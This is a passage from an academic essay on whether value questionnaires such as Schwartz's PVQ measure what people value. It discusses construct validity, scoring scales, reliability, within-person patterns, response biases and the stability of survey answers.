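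Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), writing about well-being research in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, complain that researchers rarely face such disagreements. In principle, they say, a validated measure respects three kinds of evidence: a plausible theory of the construct, the pattern of people's answers, and other knowledge about how the construct behaves. They accept this logic, but argue that in practice researchers attend mostly to statistics and neglect theory. They describe two ways this goes wrong.

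Researchers can't use correlations alone to choose between two measures that both look respectable. For example, answers to questions about life satisfaction track income more closely than answers to questions about feelings do. Answers about feelings are more closely related to whether people had friends to count on and were treated with respect. Both patterns are plausible, so researchers need a view of what well-being is to decide which questions measure it better.

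Questionnaires designed without enough attention to theory can also end up with the wrong items. PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, came from a long list of English mood words that its designers shortened using factor analysis. It includes "alert" and "attentive" but not joy, sadness or peace of mind.

The complaint about PANAS applies least to values, since Schwartz began with a theory of what people need and wrote items to fit it. Some later revisions do rely on statistics. Saris and colleagues suggest dropping the forgiveness item from the benevolence scale because it correlates poorly with the others. That would make the scale more consistent, but correlations can't show whether forgiving people is part of caring about them.

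The complaint about correlations partly applies here too. Schwartz's circle predicts a pattern of stronger and weaker relations, which is harder to satisfy than a loose expectation that good things go together. But a fit with the circle doesn't show which account of valuing is right. Suppose people answer one questionnaire about what they judge to be good and another about what moves them. Both questionnaires could reproduce the circle and correlate with recycling as expected, yet give Lena different value profiles.

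Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to add a fourth condition, "normative validity", which requires a measure to reflect what is important about the construct. Their proposal also depends on the premise that well-being is by definition worth having. It does not transfer directly to values, because a questionnaire can record that Marta values nature whether or not she should. It becomes relevant when someone uses her profile to decide how to treat her. A counsellor who wants to respect her values needs a measure that separates them from cravings and old habits, which the counsellor has less reason to respect.

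*Is Well-being a Number?*, a later piece by Alexandrova, compares a person's well-being to a stew, in which more of one ingredient is not always better and the right amount depends on the rest. A scale that combines the ingredients by one rule for everybody therefore cannot measure how well a particular person is doing overall, though it may work for a specific group, such as refugee children, who nearly all need safety, food and care. The PVQ avoids the worst of this problem because it doesn't add the 19 values into a total. But it still applies one rule to everyone within each value. For example, the three nature items count equally, whatever nature means to the person answering.

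### A sceptic whom correlations cannot move

Even if researchers did everything Alexandrova and Haybron ask, a philosopher might still deny that they had measured the right thing. Lange and Grünbaum (2023) argue in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* that construct validation cannot answer one kind of sceptic about well-being scales. This sceptic holds that well-being is an evaluative matter, which we should settle by careful reflection, thought experiments and counterexamples, not by survey data.

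Passing a test supports a theory only if the theory could have failed it. Researchers must therefore be willing to revise their account of well-being if the correlations repeatedly contradict it. The sceptic is unwilling to do so, and therefore has no reason to treat correlations that fit the account as evidence for it.

Lange and Grünbaum consider several replies, including that data never strictly force anyone to give up a theory, because the scale may always be at fault. The sceptic could therefore accept validation without having to give anything up. They answer that a researcher must at least give reasons for keeping a theory when contrary evidence accumulates. If no amount of evidence could count against the theory, favourable evidence wouldn't support it either.

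Another reply, drawn from Alexandrova's work, is that philosophers need not revise their general theories of well-being in response to data, as long as accounts of what is good for a specific group, such as children or cancer patients, stay open to revision. But a philosopher who is sure that well-being is pleasure will want the account for cancer patients to be about pleasure too. Data could then help translate the theory into a questionnaire, but not help choose the theory.

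A third reply draws on the history of measuring temperature. People began with their sense of hot and cold, built thermometers that roughly agreed with it, and then used the thermometers to correct it. Theory and instrument improved together, and perhaps measures of well-being can improve in the same way. The sceptic can respond that temperature, unlike well-being, has no evaluative side. Lange and Grünbaum conclude that the compromise and the appeal to temperature both assume what the sceptic denies. They don't think the sceptic has won, because anyone who rejects validation needs some other way to justify using well-being scores in public policy.

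Researchers on values are in a somewhat better position. It is a psychological fact that Marta values nature, even if the worth of nature is not, so it is less strange to let evidence shape our account of valuing. But the usual arguments about what valuing is are the kind the sceptic favours. The cases of Anton and Lena are counterexamples to definitions, and they would work equally well if neither person existed. No correlation, even in a survey of thousands, would show whether Tomas values nature or merely has a habit.

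The comparison with temperature is also weaker than it looks. Cronbach and Meehl note that psychologists first trusted intelligence tests because the scores agreed with teachers' judgements, and later trusted the scores over the teachers. It is hard to imagine trusting the PVQ over Marta in the same way. If she saw her low score for stimulation and objected, after careful thought, that she valued excitement highly, we would suspect the questionnaire, because the score was based on her own comparison of herself with a stranger.

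A researcher can avoid the dispute by claiming less. Lange and Grünbaum distinguish theories of what well-being is from theories of how its likely signs relate to one another. A values researcher could likewise say only that the PVQ measures which portraits people find like themselves, and that their answers form a circular pattern and correlate with certain attitudes and actions. The sceptic has no reason to object to these claims, but to conclude from them that Marta values nature, the researcher still has to defend an account of valuing.

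### Quantities or only an order?

Even if the PVQ picks out the right attribute, its scores may imply too much about it. The psychologist Joel Michell has asked whether psychological attributes are quantities. Length is a quantity because two rods laid end to end can match a third, so it makes sense to say that one rod is twice as long as another, or that two differences in length are equal. Nobody has shown that anything similar holds for how much people value things. Lange and Grünbaum cite Michell for the argument that a purely qualitative attribute can't be measured, but they set it aside and define measurement more loosely as assigning numbers by a rule, a definition the PVQ meets just by having a scoring key.

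An intermediate possibility is that people value some things more than others, but not by any definite amount. Even if the attribute is a quantity, the answer scale may record only its order. Marta's answer depends both on how much something matters to her and on how readily she calls a stranger "like me". The step from "not like me" to "a little like me" may not be the same size as the step from "like me" to "very much like me".

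If only the order counts, any six rising numbers would do as well as 1 to 6. Suppose we keep 1 to 5 but score "very much like me" as 8. Someone who marks the three nature items 6, 6 and 2 and the three security items 5, 5 and 5 now gets a different result:

| | Nature | Security | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 1 to 6 | 4.67 | 5 | Security |
| Top answer scored 8 | 6 | 5 | Nature |

The person's answers are the same, but the two values have changed places. The new scoring can also make identical centred profiles differ. Ines and Jonas both had centred profiles of +1, 0 and −1 on the three-value questionnaire. If each of those scores was a single answer, the new scoring leaves Jonas's profile unchanged but changes Ines's to about +2.3, −0.7 and −1.7.

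Some conclusions do not depend on the numbers assigned to the answers. Ines and Jonas both still put nature first and achievement last. If Marta marked security 3, 4 and 5, her marks of 4, 5 and 6 for nature would put nature higher on any rising scale, because each of her lowest, middle and highest marks for nature is above the matching mark for security. Researchers can also still count how many people chose "like me" or better. But they can no longer say how large the gaps are, so they can't claim that Marta's nature score lies 0.8 above her average.

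The circle may largely survive too. According to Saris and colleagues, the early evidence for it came from a non-metric technique, which places more closely related items nearer together on a map. It uses the order of the correlations, not their exact size. The correlations may still depend on how the answers are scored, but a researcher who distrusts the scoring can compute them from ranks.

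## How much does a profile say about one person?

Even if we accept the scoring from 1 to 6, Marta's scores contain some random error. She may misread an item, hesitate between two answers, or lose patience around the fortieth portrait. Reliability is the degree to which scores are free of such error. It ranges from 0, when the differences between people's scores are entirely due to error, to 1, when none of the differences are.

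Researchers usually estimate reliability from one sitting, by checking how closely people's answers to items about the same value agree. For *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, 271 psychology students in Cardiff filled in the 57-item form. The reliability coefficients for the 19 values ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for nature.

### The error in a single score

The standard error of measurement turns such a coefficient into points on the answer scale:

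standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. If we assume an SD of 1 point for both values, the errors are:

- humility: 1 × √0.41 = 0.64
- nature: 1 × √0.13 = 0.36

Suppose Marta could fill in the form many times without remembering her earlier answers. About 95% of her humility scores would fall within 1.96 standard errors of their average, or 1.25 points either way. A single humility score of 4 is therefore compatible with an average anywhere from about 2.7 to 5.3, which is most of the range from "not like me" to "very much like me".

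The difference between Marta's nature and humility scores includes the measurement error in both. Its standard error is √(0.41 + 0.13) = 0.73, and 1.96 times that is 1.44. If Marta valued nature and humility equally, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 1.44 only about one time in twenty. Each score is an average of three answers, so gaps come in steps of a third, and the smallest possible gap above 1.44 is 1.67. If she scores 5 for nature and 4 for humility, the researcher can't rule out that she values them equally. The 19 scores form 171 pairs, so someone who valued all 19 things equally would still show, on average, eight or nine gaps that pass a 95% test.

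These figures depend on several assumptions:

- *The spread.* Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, report SDs from 0.77 to 1.20 for the ten older values among 54,673 Europeans. With an SD at either end of that range, the gap would have to be about 1.1 or 1.7 points instead of 1.44.
- *Independent errors.* If Marta marks everything a little high on a good day, the errors in her two scores partly cancel when the researcher subtracts one from the other.
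- *The coefficient.* Agreement between items in one sitting misses any error that changes from day to day. It can also be low because the items cover different parts of a value, and not because people answer carelessly.
- *The sample.* Most of the Cardiff respondents were young women, and reliability may differ in other groups.
- *The same error for everyone.* Marta may answer more carefully than a typical student.

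Comparing Marta with Jonas is no easier. Their humility scores would have to differ by about 1.8 points, and their nature scores by 1.0, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. But random errors largely cancel in an average over 400 people, and the error for humility shrinks from 0.64 to 0.03. The researcher still has to allow for who happened to be in the sample, but the humility scale may distinguish Marta's home town from Jonas's quite well, even if it is too coarse to compare the two of them.

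Shorter forms make the problem worse for individuals. If one item replaced three equally good ones, the Spearman–Brown formula for shortened tests would give reliabilities of about 0.32 for humility and 0.69 for nature.

### Patterns across people and patterns within a person

Longer questionnaires would reduce these errors, but they would not show that Marta's values are related to each other in the same way as values in a large sample of people. The next table gives invented scores for stimulation and security on three occasions.

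| | January | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 and 4 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 6 |
| Marta | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
| Jonas | 3 and 2 | 4 and 3 | 5 and 4 |

For each of these three people, stimulation and security scores rise together over the year. But in any one month, whoever scores higher on stimulation scores lower on security. A researcher who surveyed them only once would therefore conclude that the two values conflict, as Schwartz's circle predicts.

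*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, explains why psychologists should not apply conclusions about differences between people to what happens within one person. The usual statistical models support the claim that a less intelligent person in Einstein's place would have scored lower on an intelligence test, but not the claim that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. These models describe how people differ, not what happens in Einstein's head when he continues the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8.

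With height, a change in one person has the same effect as a difference between people. Someone in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Nobody has shown that intelligence or valuing nature works this way. A researcher may know that people with higher nature scores recycle more without knowing whether Marta would recycle more if nature came to matter more to her.

A pattern found in a large sample may not hold for most of its members. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and others in which people followed different models, some with one hidden variable, some with two, and so on. When the researchers pooled the simulated people's answers from a single occasion, a simple model with one or two hidden variables fitted excellently, even where it was wrong for most of them.

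Molenaar made the general point in 2004 using ergodicity, a concept from mathematics. A process is ergodic if variation across individuals at one time has the same structure as variation within one individual over time. Roughly, this requires that everyone follow the same model and that the model not change over time. According to *Ergodicity in psychology*, Molenaar thought psychological processes were extremely unlikely to meet these conditions, and concluded that "What is lacking is the scientific study of the individual".

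The circle can still help us understand Marta, but her own answers have to provide the evidence that she fits it. Borsboom and colleagues thought that a state such as mood might vary along the same dimension within people as between them. A perfectly stable trait would explain how people differ, but it would not vary within a person, so differences between repeated measurements of one person would be almost entirely error.

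The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a hidden variable cannot cause anything unless it does so within individuals. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that the objection shows how strong the assumptions behind these models are. If Weinberger is right, a researcher who claims that valuing nature causes people's answers is already making a claim about Marta, and data about differences between people are even weaker evidence for it.

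### One map for people and values

Schwartz's theory does make a claim about individuals. It implies that a person who puts stimulation first will tend to put security low. Ingwer Borg, Anat Bardi and Schwartz tested this in a study published online in 2015. They used five samples, which Borg and Bardi describe in their later paper:

- 327 British psychology students, who filled in the older Schwartz Value Survey;
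- 69 British students of various subjects, who filled in the 40-item PVQ;
- 2,261 people representative of British residents, who filled in the 21-item form;
- 151 adults in the United States, who filled in the 40-item form;
- 75 students in Iran, who filled in the 40-item form in Farsi.

Their method, called unfolding, draws a map with one point for each person and one for each of the ten values. The researchers turn ratings into distances, so that the more important a value is to Marta, the closer it should be to her point. A computer program then moves all the points until the distances on the map match the distances from the ratings as closely as possible. A number called stress, based on the squared mismatches, measures how much mismatch remains. The program does not use the assumption that the values form a circle.

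In all five samples the values formed a circle anyway, largely in the order Schwartz had predicted, and the map represented most individuals well. Correlations across people can't show how well the circle fits individuals. If Marta gave top marks to both stimulation and security, which lie on opposite sides of the circle, no point on the map would be close to both, so the program would have to put her somewhere in between and misrepresent her answers. The good fit suggests that few people answer this way.

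But everyone shares the same ten value points, so the test shows whether Marta's answers fit a common circle, not what her own circle would look like. Her answers also come from one sitting. All three people in the invented table could fit the map in January, May and September even though their scores for stimulation and security rise together over those months. A good fit also doesn't show that the answers express what respondents value, since they could reproduce the circle by reporting what they think goes together in a sensible person.

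Researchers turn ratings into distances by subtracting each rating from a constant, and how much the fit means also depends on the constant they choose. With a constant of 1, Ines's centred scores of +1, 0 and −1 become distances of 0, 1 and 2. With a constant of 100, they become 99, 100 and 101, so a map that put her equally far from all three values would be almost right. Borg and Bardi point out that a very large constant always makes the fit look perfect, with the values in a circle and everybody crowded at its centre. The top of the answer scale is a natural constant for raw ratings, but the choice is less clear for centred ratings, which the 2015 study used.

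Borg and Bardi reanalyzed the same five samples with raw ratings. The circle disappeared on a flat map of the 69 students, but when they allowed a third dimension, the ten values lay almost exactly in one plane and formed the circle there. The third dimension mostly reflected how high people's ratings were on average, so the circle does not depend on the constant chosen for centred scores.

An earlier test by Tobias Gollan and Erich Witte compared each person's profile with an ideal wave, which peaks at one value and falls to its lowest point at the opposite one. The wave can peak at any of the ten values, and the researcher keeps the best match. By a rule of thumb, a correlation of at least 0.50 counts as a good fit. Collins, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children*, used this method on 329 Australian children aged 5 to 12 and concluded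 that the circle was already present in individual children. The 0.50 threshold is low for a single profile, because by a rough calculation about one in three people who ranked the ten values at random would reach it. The method can show that a group contains far more good fits than chance would produce, but a correlation of 0.55 for one child is weak evidence about that child.

Repeated measurements come closer to what Molenaar asked for. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi and Lee, 2009) found that when one value became more important to people, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall. This is evidence against the pattern in the invented table, though individual changes can still depart from this tendency.

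In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) repeatedly asked 374 people what they were doing and which values mattered in it, collecting reports on 13,873 single acts. The circle appeared for acts people had chosen but not for the rest. This fits the theory, because values are supposed to conflict when someone makes a choice. But the order of importance of values in the acts differed substantially from their order in people's general priorities. Marta's acts may follow the circle even if her profile is a poor guide to which value matters in a given act.

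A later study, *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021), compared patterns across and within people, both for general priorities and for everyday actions. All four patterns resembled the circle to some degree but also deviated from it. The circle is therefore a reasonable first guess for Marta, but if her answers depart from it, the researcher should not assume that she made a mistake.

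### Agreeing with everything

Comparing Marta with Jonas also requires a 5 from her to mean the same as a 5 from him. Some people tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. Someone with this habit would rate the adventurer, the rule-follower and the nature lover all as "like me".

Raw value ratings do show this kind of pattern. In Borg and Bardi's six samples (the five above and the large European survey), between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the ten values were positive, even though some of the values are opposed in the theory. The largest single difference between respondents was almost identical to their average rating, which means that people differed most in how high they rated the values overall.

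Centring removes this difference because it is assumed to be mostly style. Borg and Bardi suspect that it is partly substantive, and that people with high averages are guided more by values in general. In the European survey, the average rating correlated 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself and 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life, but only 0.07 with attending religious services. They expected this pattern, because a general devotion to values should matter more for a sense of direction than for one specific habit.

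The first of these correlations is weak support, because respondents answered that question on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", and people who agree with everything would agree with that too. The question about direction ran from "not at all" to "completely", so a habit of agreeing explains less there, but people who like to present themselves favourably might score high on both. Borg and Bardi also cite contrary evidence that, among people with little schooling, personality questionnaires showed the expected five traits clearly only after researchers subtracted each person's average answer. In any case, a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the differences between people, far too little to tell whether Ines's high marks reflect how she answers surveys or what she believes.

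Collins and colleagues avoided the problem by not asking the children to rate anything on a scale. Each child saw sets of five short animations and picked the one most like them and the one least like them. Every value appeared five times, and its score was the number of "most" choices minus the number of "least" choices, divided by five. This kept children from rating every value highly, but the scores are only relative, as in Rokeach's rankings.

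### Comparing oneself with one's neighbours

People also judge themselves against those around them. Suppose Marta lives among activists who chain themselves to trees. She recycles and gives to a conservation charity but thinks of herself as lukewarm, so she marks 4. Jonas does the same in a town where nobody else does, and marks 6. The portrait describes a woman to whom caring for nature is important, but not how important it is to her, so Marta and Jonas each set the standard from experience.

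The psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues named this the reference-group effect in 2002. Experts on East Asia and North America agreed that East Asians were more collectivistic, but questionnaire averages did not show the expected difference. When the researchers told people whom to compare themselves with, the difference grew. Centring would not correct Marta's 4, because her neighbours have shifted her standard for nature but perhaps not for other values.

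In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed a remedy called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves and the same few short descriptions of invented people. A vignette for nature might describe Eva, who gives up flying and signs petitions but would not pay higher taxes to save a forest. If Marta rates Eva 3 and herself 4, she places herself above Eva. If Jonas rates both Eva and himself 6, he places himself level with her. Marta then ranks above Jonas, although she gave herself a lower rating. King's group applied the method to questions about political influence. Chinese respondents had reported more say in government than Mexican respondents, but adjusting for the vignettes reversed the order.

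The correction works only if respondents understand the vignettes in the same way and judge themselves by the standard they apply to the invented people. Both conditions are doubtful for values. One respondent may think Eva is devoted to nature, while another thinks she is showing off. Marta may also judge Eva by Eva's conduct but herself by her own feelings. The portraits in the PVQ don't serve as vignettes, because respondents never rate how much they think the person in the portrait values anything.

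### Comparing countries

When researchers compare countries, they can test whether a questionnaire works in the same way in each. They distinguish three levels of equivalence, each more demanding than the last:

- *Configural:* the same items belong together in every country.
- *Metric:* the same increase in a value goes with the same increase in the answers, so researchers can compare how the value relates to other things.
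- *Scalar:* people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, so researchers can also compare the countries' averages.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a study comparing language models' survey answers with those of Europeans, summarizes the dispute. One group of researchers found that value scales from the World Values Survey lacked even the first two levels of equivalence outside rich post-industrial democracies. Others found metric equivalence for the short PVQ in the European Social Survey. Metric equivalence supports asking whether security relates to age in the same way in Portugal and Norway, but it does not by itself support the claim that the Portuguese value security more.

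Even scalar equivalence would not settle how Marta and Jonas compare, because it concerns averages. Two countries can have the same average error while each contains people who rate themselves generously, people who rate themselves strictly and people who live among activists. Someone would have to ask Marta what she meant by her 4 to find out which of these she is.

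## Do people have settled values to report when they are asked?

Asking Marta what she meant by her 4 would help only if she had something definite in mind. On one account of how people answer surveys, she did, because she looked up an attitude to nature stored in her memory and reported it with a little error. On another account, she composed an answer on the spot from whatever the item brought to mind, such as a walk the previous weekend, a flight she felt bad about, or the neighbour who chains himself to trees. A week later, other things might come to mind, and she might mark 6.

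### People who answer without an opinion

Political scientists ran into this problem when they studied opinions on policy. In the late 1950s, researchers interviewed the same Americans several times, about two years apart, on issues such as foreign aid and school desegregation. Philip Converse analysed the answers in a 1964 essay. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

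People's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the first answers should have been the weaker predictor. Converse concluded that, on any one issue, some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer more or less at random. This explanation fitted the data almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private companies should provide housing and electricity. He estimated that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion on that question.

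Other researchers objected that people do have stable attitudes, and that vague questions make their answers fluctuate. But Converse had found that people who raised an issue unprompted in the interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard question about it, so the questions seemed to work for respondents who cared about the issue.

Converse also found that answers were less stable the further a topic was from people's daily lives. Probably few people, then, answer at random when asked whether their friends matter to them. They may come closer to doing so when asked about a goal they have never had to think about.

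### Composing an answer from what comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject both the coin-tossers and the fixed attitudes hidden behind vague questions. They think most people carry around a mix of considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other. Their model has three assumptions:

- Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
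- They answer by averaging the considerations that are on their minds at that moment.
- Which ones are on their minds is partly chance, but things they have thought about recently are more likely to come up.

Suppose 80% of the considerations a woman could call to mind about public spending favour it and 20% count against it. If she answers with the first one that occurs to her, she favours spending 80% of the time, and the chance that she gives the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If she thinks of three considerations and goes with the majority, she favours spending about 90% of the time, and the chance that she gives the same answer twice rises to 81%. This would explain why people who know more about politics give steadier answers.

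Zaller and Feldman tested the model on a 1987 survey in which interviewers asked people the same policy questions a month apart and wrote down what came to people's minds. In May, one respondent, a teacher, wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, did not mention schools, and again showed no sign of hesitation.

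Like the teacher, about three quarters of people voiced some conflict on each issue when interviewers asked them to stop and think before they answered. Among people whose remarks over the two interviews were evenly balanced, 50% to 63% gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue and the form of the question. Among people whose remarks all pointed one way, 73% to 96% did. The balanced groups had only 7 to 16 people each, but the pattern is what the model predicts.

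The remarks are an imperfect record of how people reached their answers. They matched the answers much more closely when people made them just after answering (correlations of 0.67 to 0.83) than just before (0.31 to 0.57). Zaller and Feldman attribute most of this difference to coding errors, but people who have just given an answer may also look for remarks that justify it.

In this model, a person's answers show a stable leaning over many interviews, as they would if she were reporting a stored attitude with error. A steady long-run average is therefore consistent with both explanations. Small changes to the interview provide better evidence. In a Cold War survey, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% when the interviewer first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The earlier question presumably made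 people think of fairness. Someone reporting a stored attitude to communist reporters would have had no reason to answer differently because of it.

None of this shows that people lack values. Zaller and Feldman deny only that most people have ready-made attitudes as specific as the usual survey questions, and a settled value could be why certain considerations keep coming up. One woman in their data spoke of self-reliance and the work ethic in both interviews, yet she switched from opposing government job guarantees to supporting them. She also felt a pull the other way, towards helping the needy or giving everyone an equal chance. Her opinion was unstable even though what mattered to her had hardly changed.

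On the PVQ, this woman would answer questions about such goals one at a time, so her answers might well be steadier than her opinion on job guarantees. But a centred profile is meant to show which of them matters more to her, and she may not have settled that.

### Giving reasons for a value

In the first experiment of *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) found that people who analysed their reasons for particular values then changed their ratings of them. This should not happen if people are reporting settled values. Maio and Olson suspected that values are truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have never needed arguments for them. In the second experiment, the ratings changed only if the researchers had not supplied arguments supporting the values. This fits their suspicion well, because people who already had good arguments would not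 have needed any from the researchers.

In *Values with Greg Maio*, an interview on the podcast Opinion Science, Maio says that people largely agree about values but have a "low cognitive arsenal" for explaining them. Marta, for example, may be sure that nature matters but struggle to say why when asked.

But people can hold a value without having arguments for it. *The Use of Social Values* (Frost, 2006), a doctoral thesis, describes an experiment in which people judged whether pairs of values and attitudes were related. They were faster when the values were important to them, and values had more links to other ideas than attitudes did. It is hard to see how values made up on the spot could be so well connected in memory, so people may have stored their values without storing arguments for them.

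The ratings people give after looking for reasons are not always better than their earlier ones. In the third experiment, Maio and Olson compared how well ratings from before and after the exercise predicted people's attitudes on related matters. The later ratings did worse, but only among high self-monitors, people who readily adjust how they present themselves to suit those around them. They may have reported whatever they could defend most easily. Other people's ratings changed but did not become worse predictors, so we cannot tell from this test which of their ratings to prefer.

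### Defending the opposite answer

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) changed people's survey answers to see whether they would notice. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements on a clipboard from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, for example that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, for example that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

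Some of the statements on the front page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When respondents folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", but the respondent's mark had not moved. The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which they had reversed.

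Respondents corrected, or later said they had suspected, a little over 40% of the reversed principles and half of the reversed issues. 69% of respondents accepted at least one reversal. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. Based on their unanimous judgements, 53% of respondents had argued at least once for the opposite of their original answer.

The people who missed reversals included some who had opinions. Hall and colleagues left out neutral answers, and the unnoticed reversals moved people's answers by 4.4 points on average. People noticed somewhat more reversals when their ratings were more extreme, but they still missed 31% when they had marked 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than others.

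Similar tricks work with simpler choices. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and sometimes received the other photograph. They missed 87% of the swaps when they happened. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people can come to like the swapped-in option more.

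Some people in the park accepted a reversal and argued for it, more plausibly because they trusted the form than because they read it carelessly. They would have seen their own mark beside a statement, taken it as good evidence of what they thought, and found reasons to support it. Careless reading may explain why some accepted the reversal, but someone who hadn't noticed that "forbidden" was now "permitted" would have gone on defending a ban.

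Participants found reasons easily because most of the statements involved a trade-off between two good things. A person who cares about both privacy and safety can argue sincerely for or against monitoring email. So the experiment is weak evidence that people lack values, but stronger evidence that many have not settled which value should take priority. A more direct test for the PVQ would be to change Marta's mark for the nature lover from 6 to 1 and ask her to explain it. To accept the new mark, she would have to deny holding the value at all, not just rank it lower.

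### How stable are value scores?

Those who think people have settled values can reply that scores would not stay the same for months if people made up their answers each time. Researchers check this with a retest correlation, which measures how closely people keep their relative positions on a value from one survey to the next. Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, cite a review by Schwartz that puts retest correlations for values at about 0.90 after a month and 0.60 after two years, for people without particular upheaval in their lives.

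Their own four studies found a wider range. The correlations ran from 0.48 to 0.76 over three months to a year among 811 pupils in and around Germany and two groups of British students. They ran from 0.26 to 0.58 over two years among 135 Australian adults, who answered a different questionnaire. For the Australians whose lives had changed less, the correlations were higher, from 0.36 to 0.68.

To compare these correlations with Converse's figures, we can convert them to shares of people. If scores follow a bell-shaped curve, a correlation of 0.60 means that about 14 people in 20 stay in the same half of the group on that value. Over a similar period, Converse found that 13 in 20 stayed on the same side of a typical policy question. The difference is surprisingly small, especially since a value score averages several answers, which cancels some of the random error in each. The comparison is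 rough, but it doesn't support the idea that values are fixed while opinions are mostly noise.

The timing is stronger evidence for settled values. If the only changes were random variation around a fixed point, the correlation would be as high after two years as after a month. Converse found that a longer gap made no difference for opinions. For values, the correlation falls from about 0.90 after a month to about 0.60 after two years, as it would if people had fairly definite values that slowly changed. However, the two figures come from different samples, and some people may remember their answers after a month.

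Stable scores can also have other causes. Marta might misread an item the same way every time. Or she might work out her answer from scratch each time but keep thinking of the same forest, because she lives next to it. Her score would then be stable for as long as she lived there.

A high retest correlation also doesn't show that a value has stayed equally important to people. If everybody's score rises by one point, nobody's relative position changes. The German pupils kept much the same positions over nine months, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.68, but power became more important to them on average and benevolence less important.

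### Values that change together

In the same four studies, when some values rose, compatible values tended to rise with them and conflicting ones tended to fall. Bardi and colleagues subtracted each person's earlier scores from their later ones and mapped which changes went together. In all four studies, the map resembled Schwartz's circle.

Bardi and colleagues used centred scores in three of the studies, so some values had to fall when others rose. But centring doesn't determine which ones fall, and the same pattern appeared in the Australian study, which did not use centred scores. A bigger reservation is that the two dimensions of the map accounted for only 33% to 36% of the variation in the changes. There were also exceptions to the pattern. For example, changes in stimulation and hedonism over three months correlated −0.26, even though they are neighbours on the circle.

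An orderly pattern of change could occur because people have a system of values and adjust it as a whole, but it could also occur if they compose their answers when asked. Suppose Marta has just come back from a sailing trip when she fills in the form again. With adventure on her mind, she rates the portraits about excitement and pleasure higher and the cautious ones lower. Her scores would move around the circle as predicted, and might move back within two weeks.

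Bardi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate lasting changes from temporary ones because they measured values only twice. Temporary changes do occur, as researchers found when they compared groups surveyed at different times. The importance of security rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its earlier level.

The Australian study gives some reason to think that part of the change was more than a passing mood. Adults who had been through more upheaval, such as the death of a spouse, showed more change in their values overall. The correlation was only 0.25, so events of this kind explained about 6% of the differences between people in how much they changed. (Whether their old answers should still count for anything after such a change is a separate question.)

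### Explaining oneself and making up one's mind

Even if Marta has settled values, she may be wrong about what they are. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own conduct. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases give an explanation that would sound plausible for anyone, without looking inside themselves at all.

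*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* compares this with forcing, a stage magic trick in which the performer steers a spectator towards one card and the spectator reports having chosen it freely.

How much this matters for a questionnaire depends on what it means to value something. If valuing nature means giving it weight in decisions, then Marta's answer is partly a claim about what influences her decisions, and she may be as wrong about that as the shoppers were. If it means judging that nature is worth protecting, she can report that judgement correctly even if she is wrong to think it explains why she recycles.

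The philosopher Richard Moran questions whether a sincere answer is a report of this kind. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he argues that people normally answer questions about what they believe by thinking about the subject, not about themselves. If someone asks Marta whether she believes the river is polluted, she thinks about the river. Her answer expresses her conclusion, which she may reach only by answering. Similarly, if someone asks whether nature matters to her, she could consider whether it is worth caring about, and so make up her mind.

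Moran discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can estimate from his record how likely he is to keep the resolution, as a friend might. But if that is all he does, he has stopped treating the resolution as his own decision. Anton is in the same position every evening. "I'll probably gamble tonight" may be an accurate prediction, but it doesn't settle whether he should gamble.

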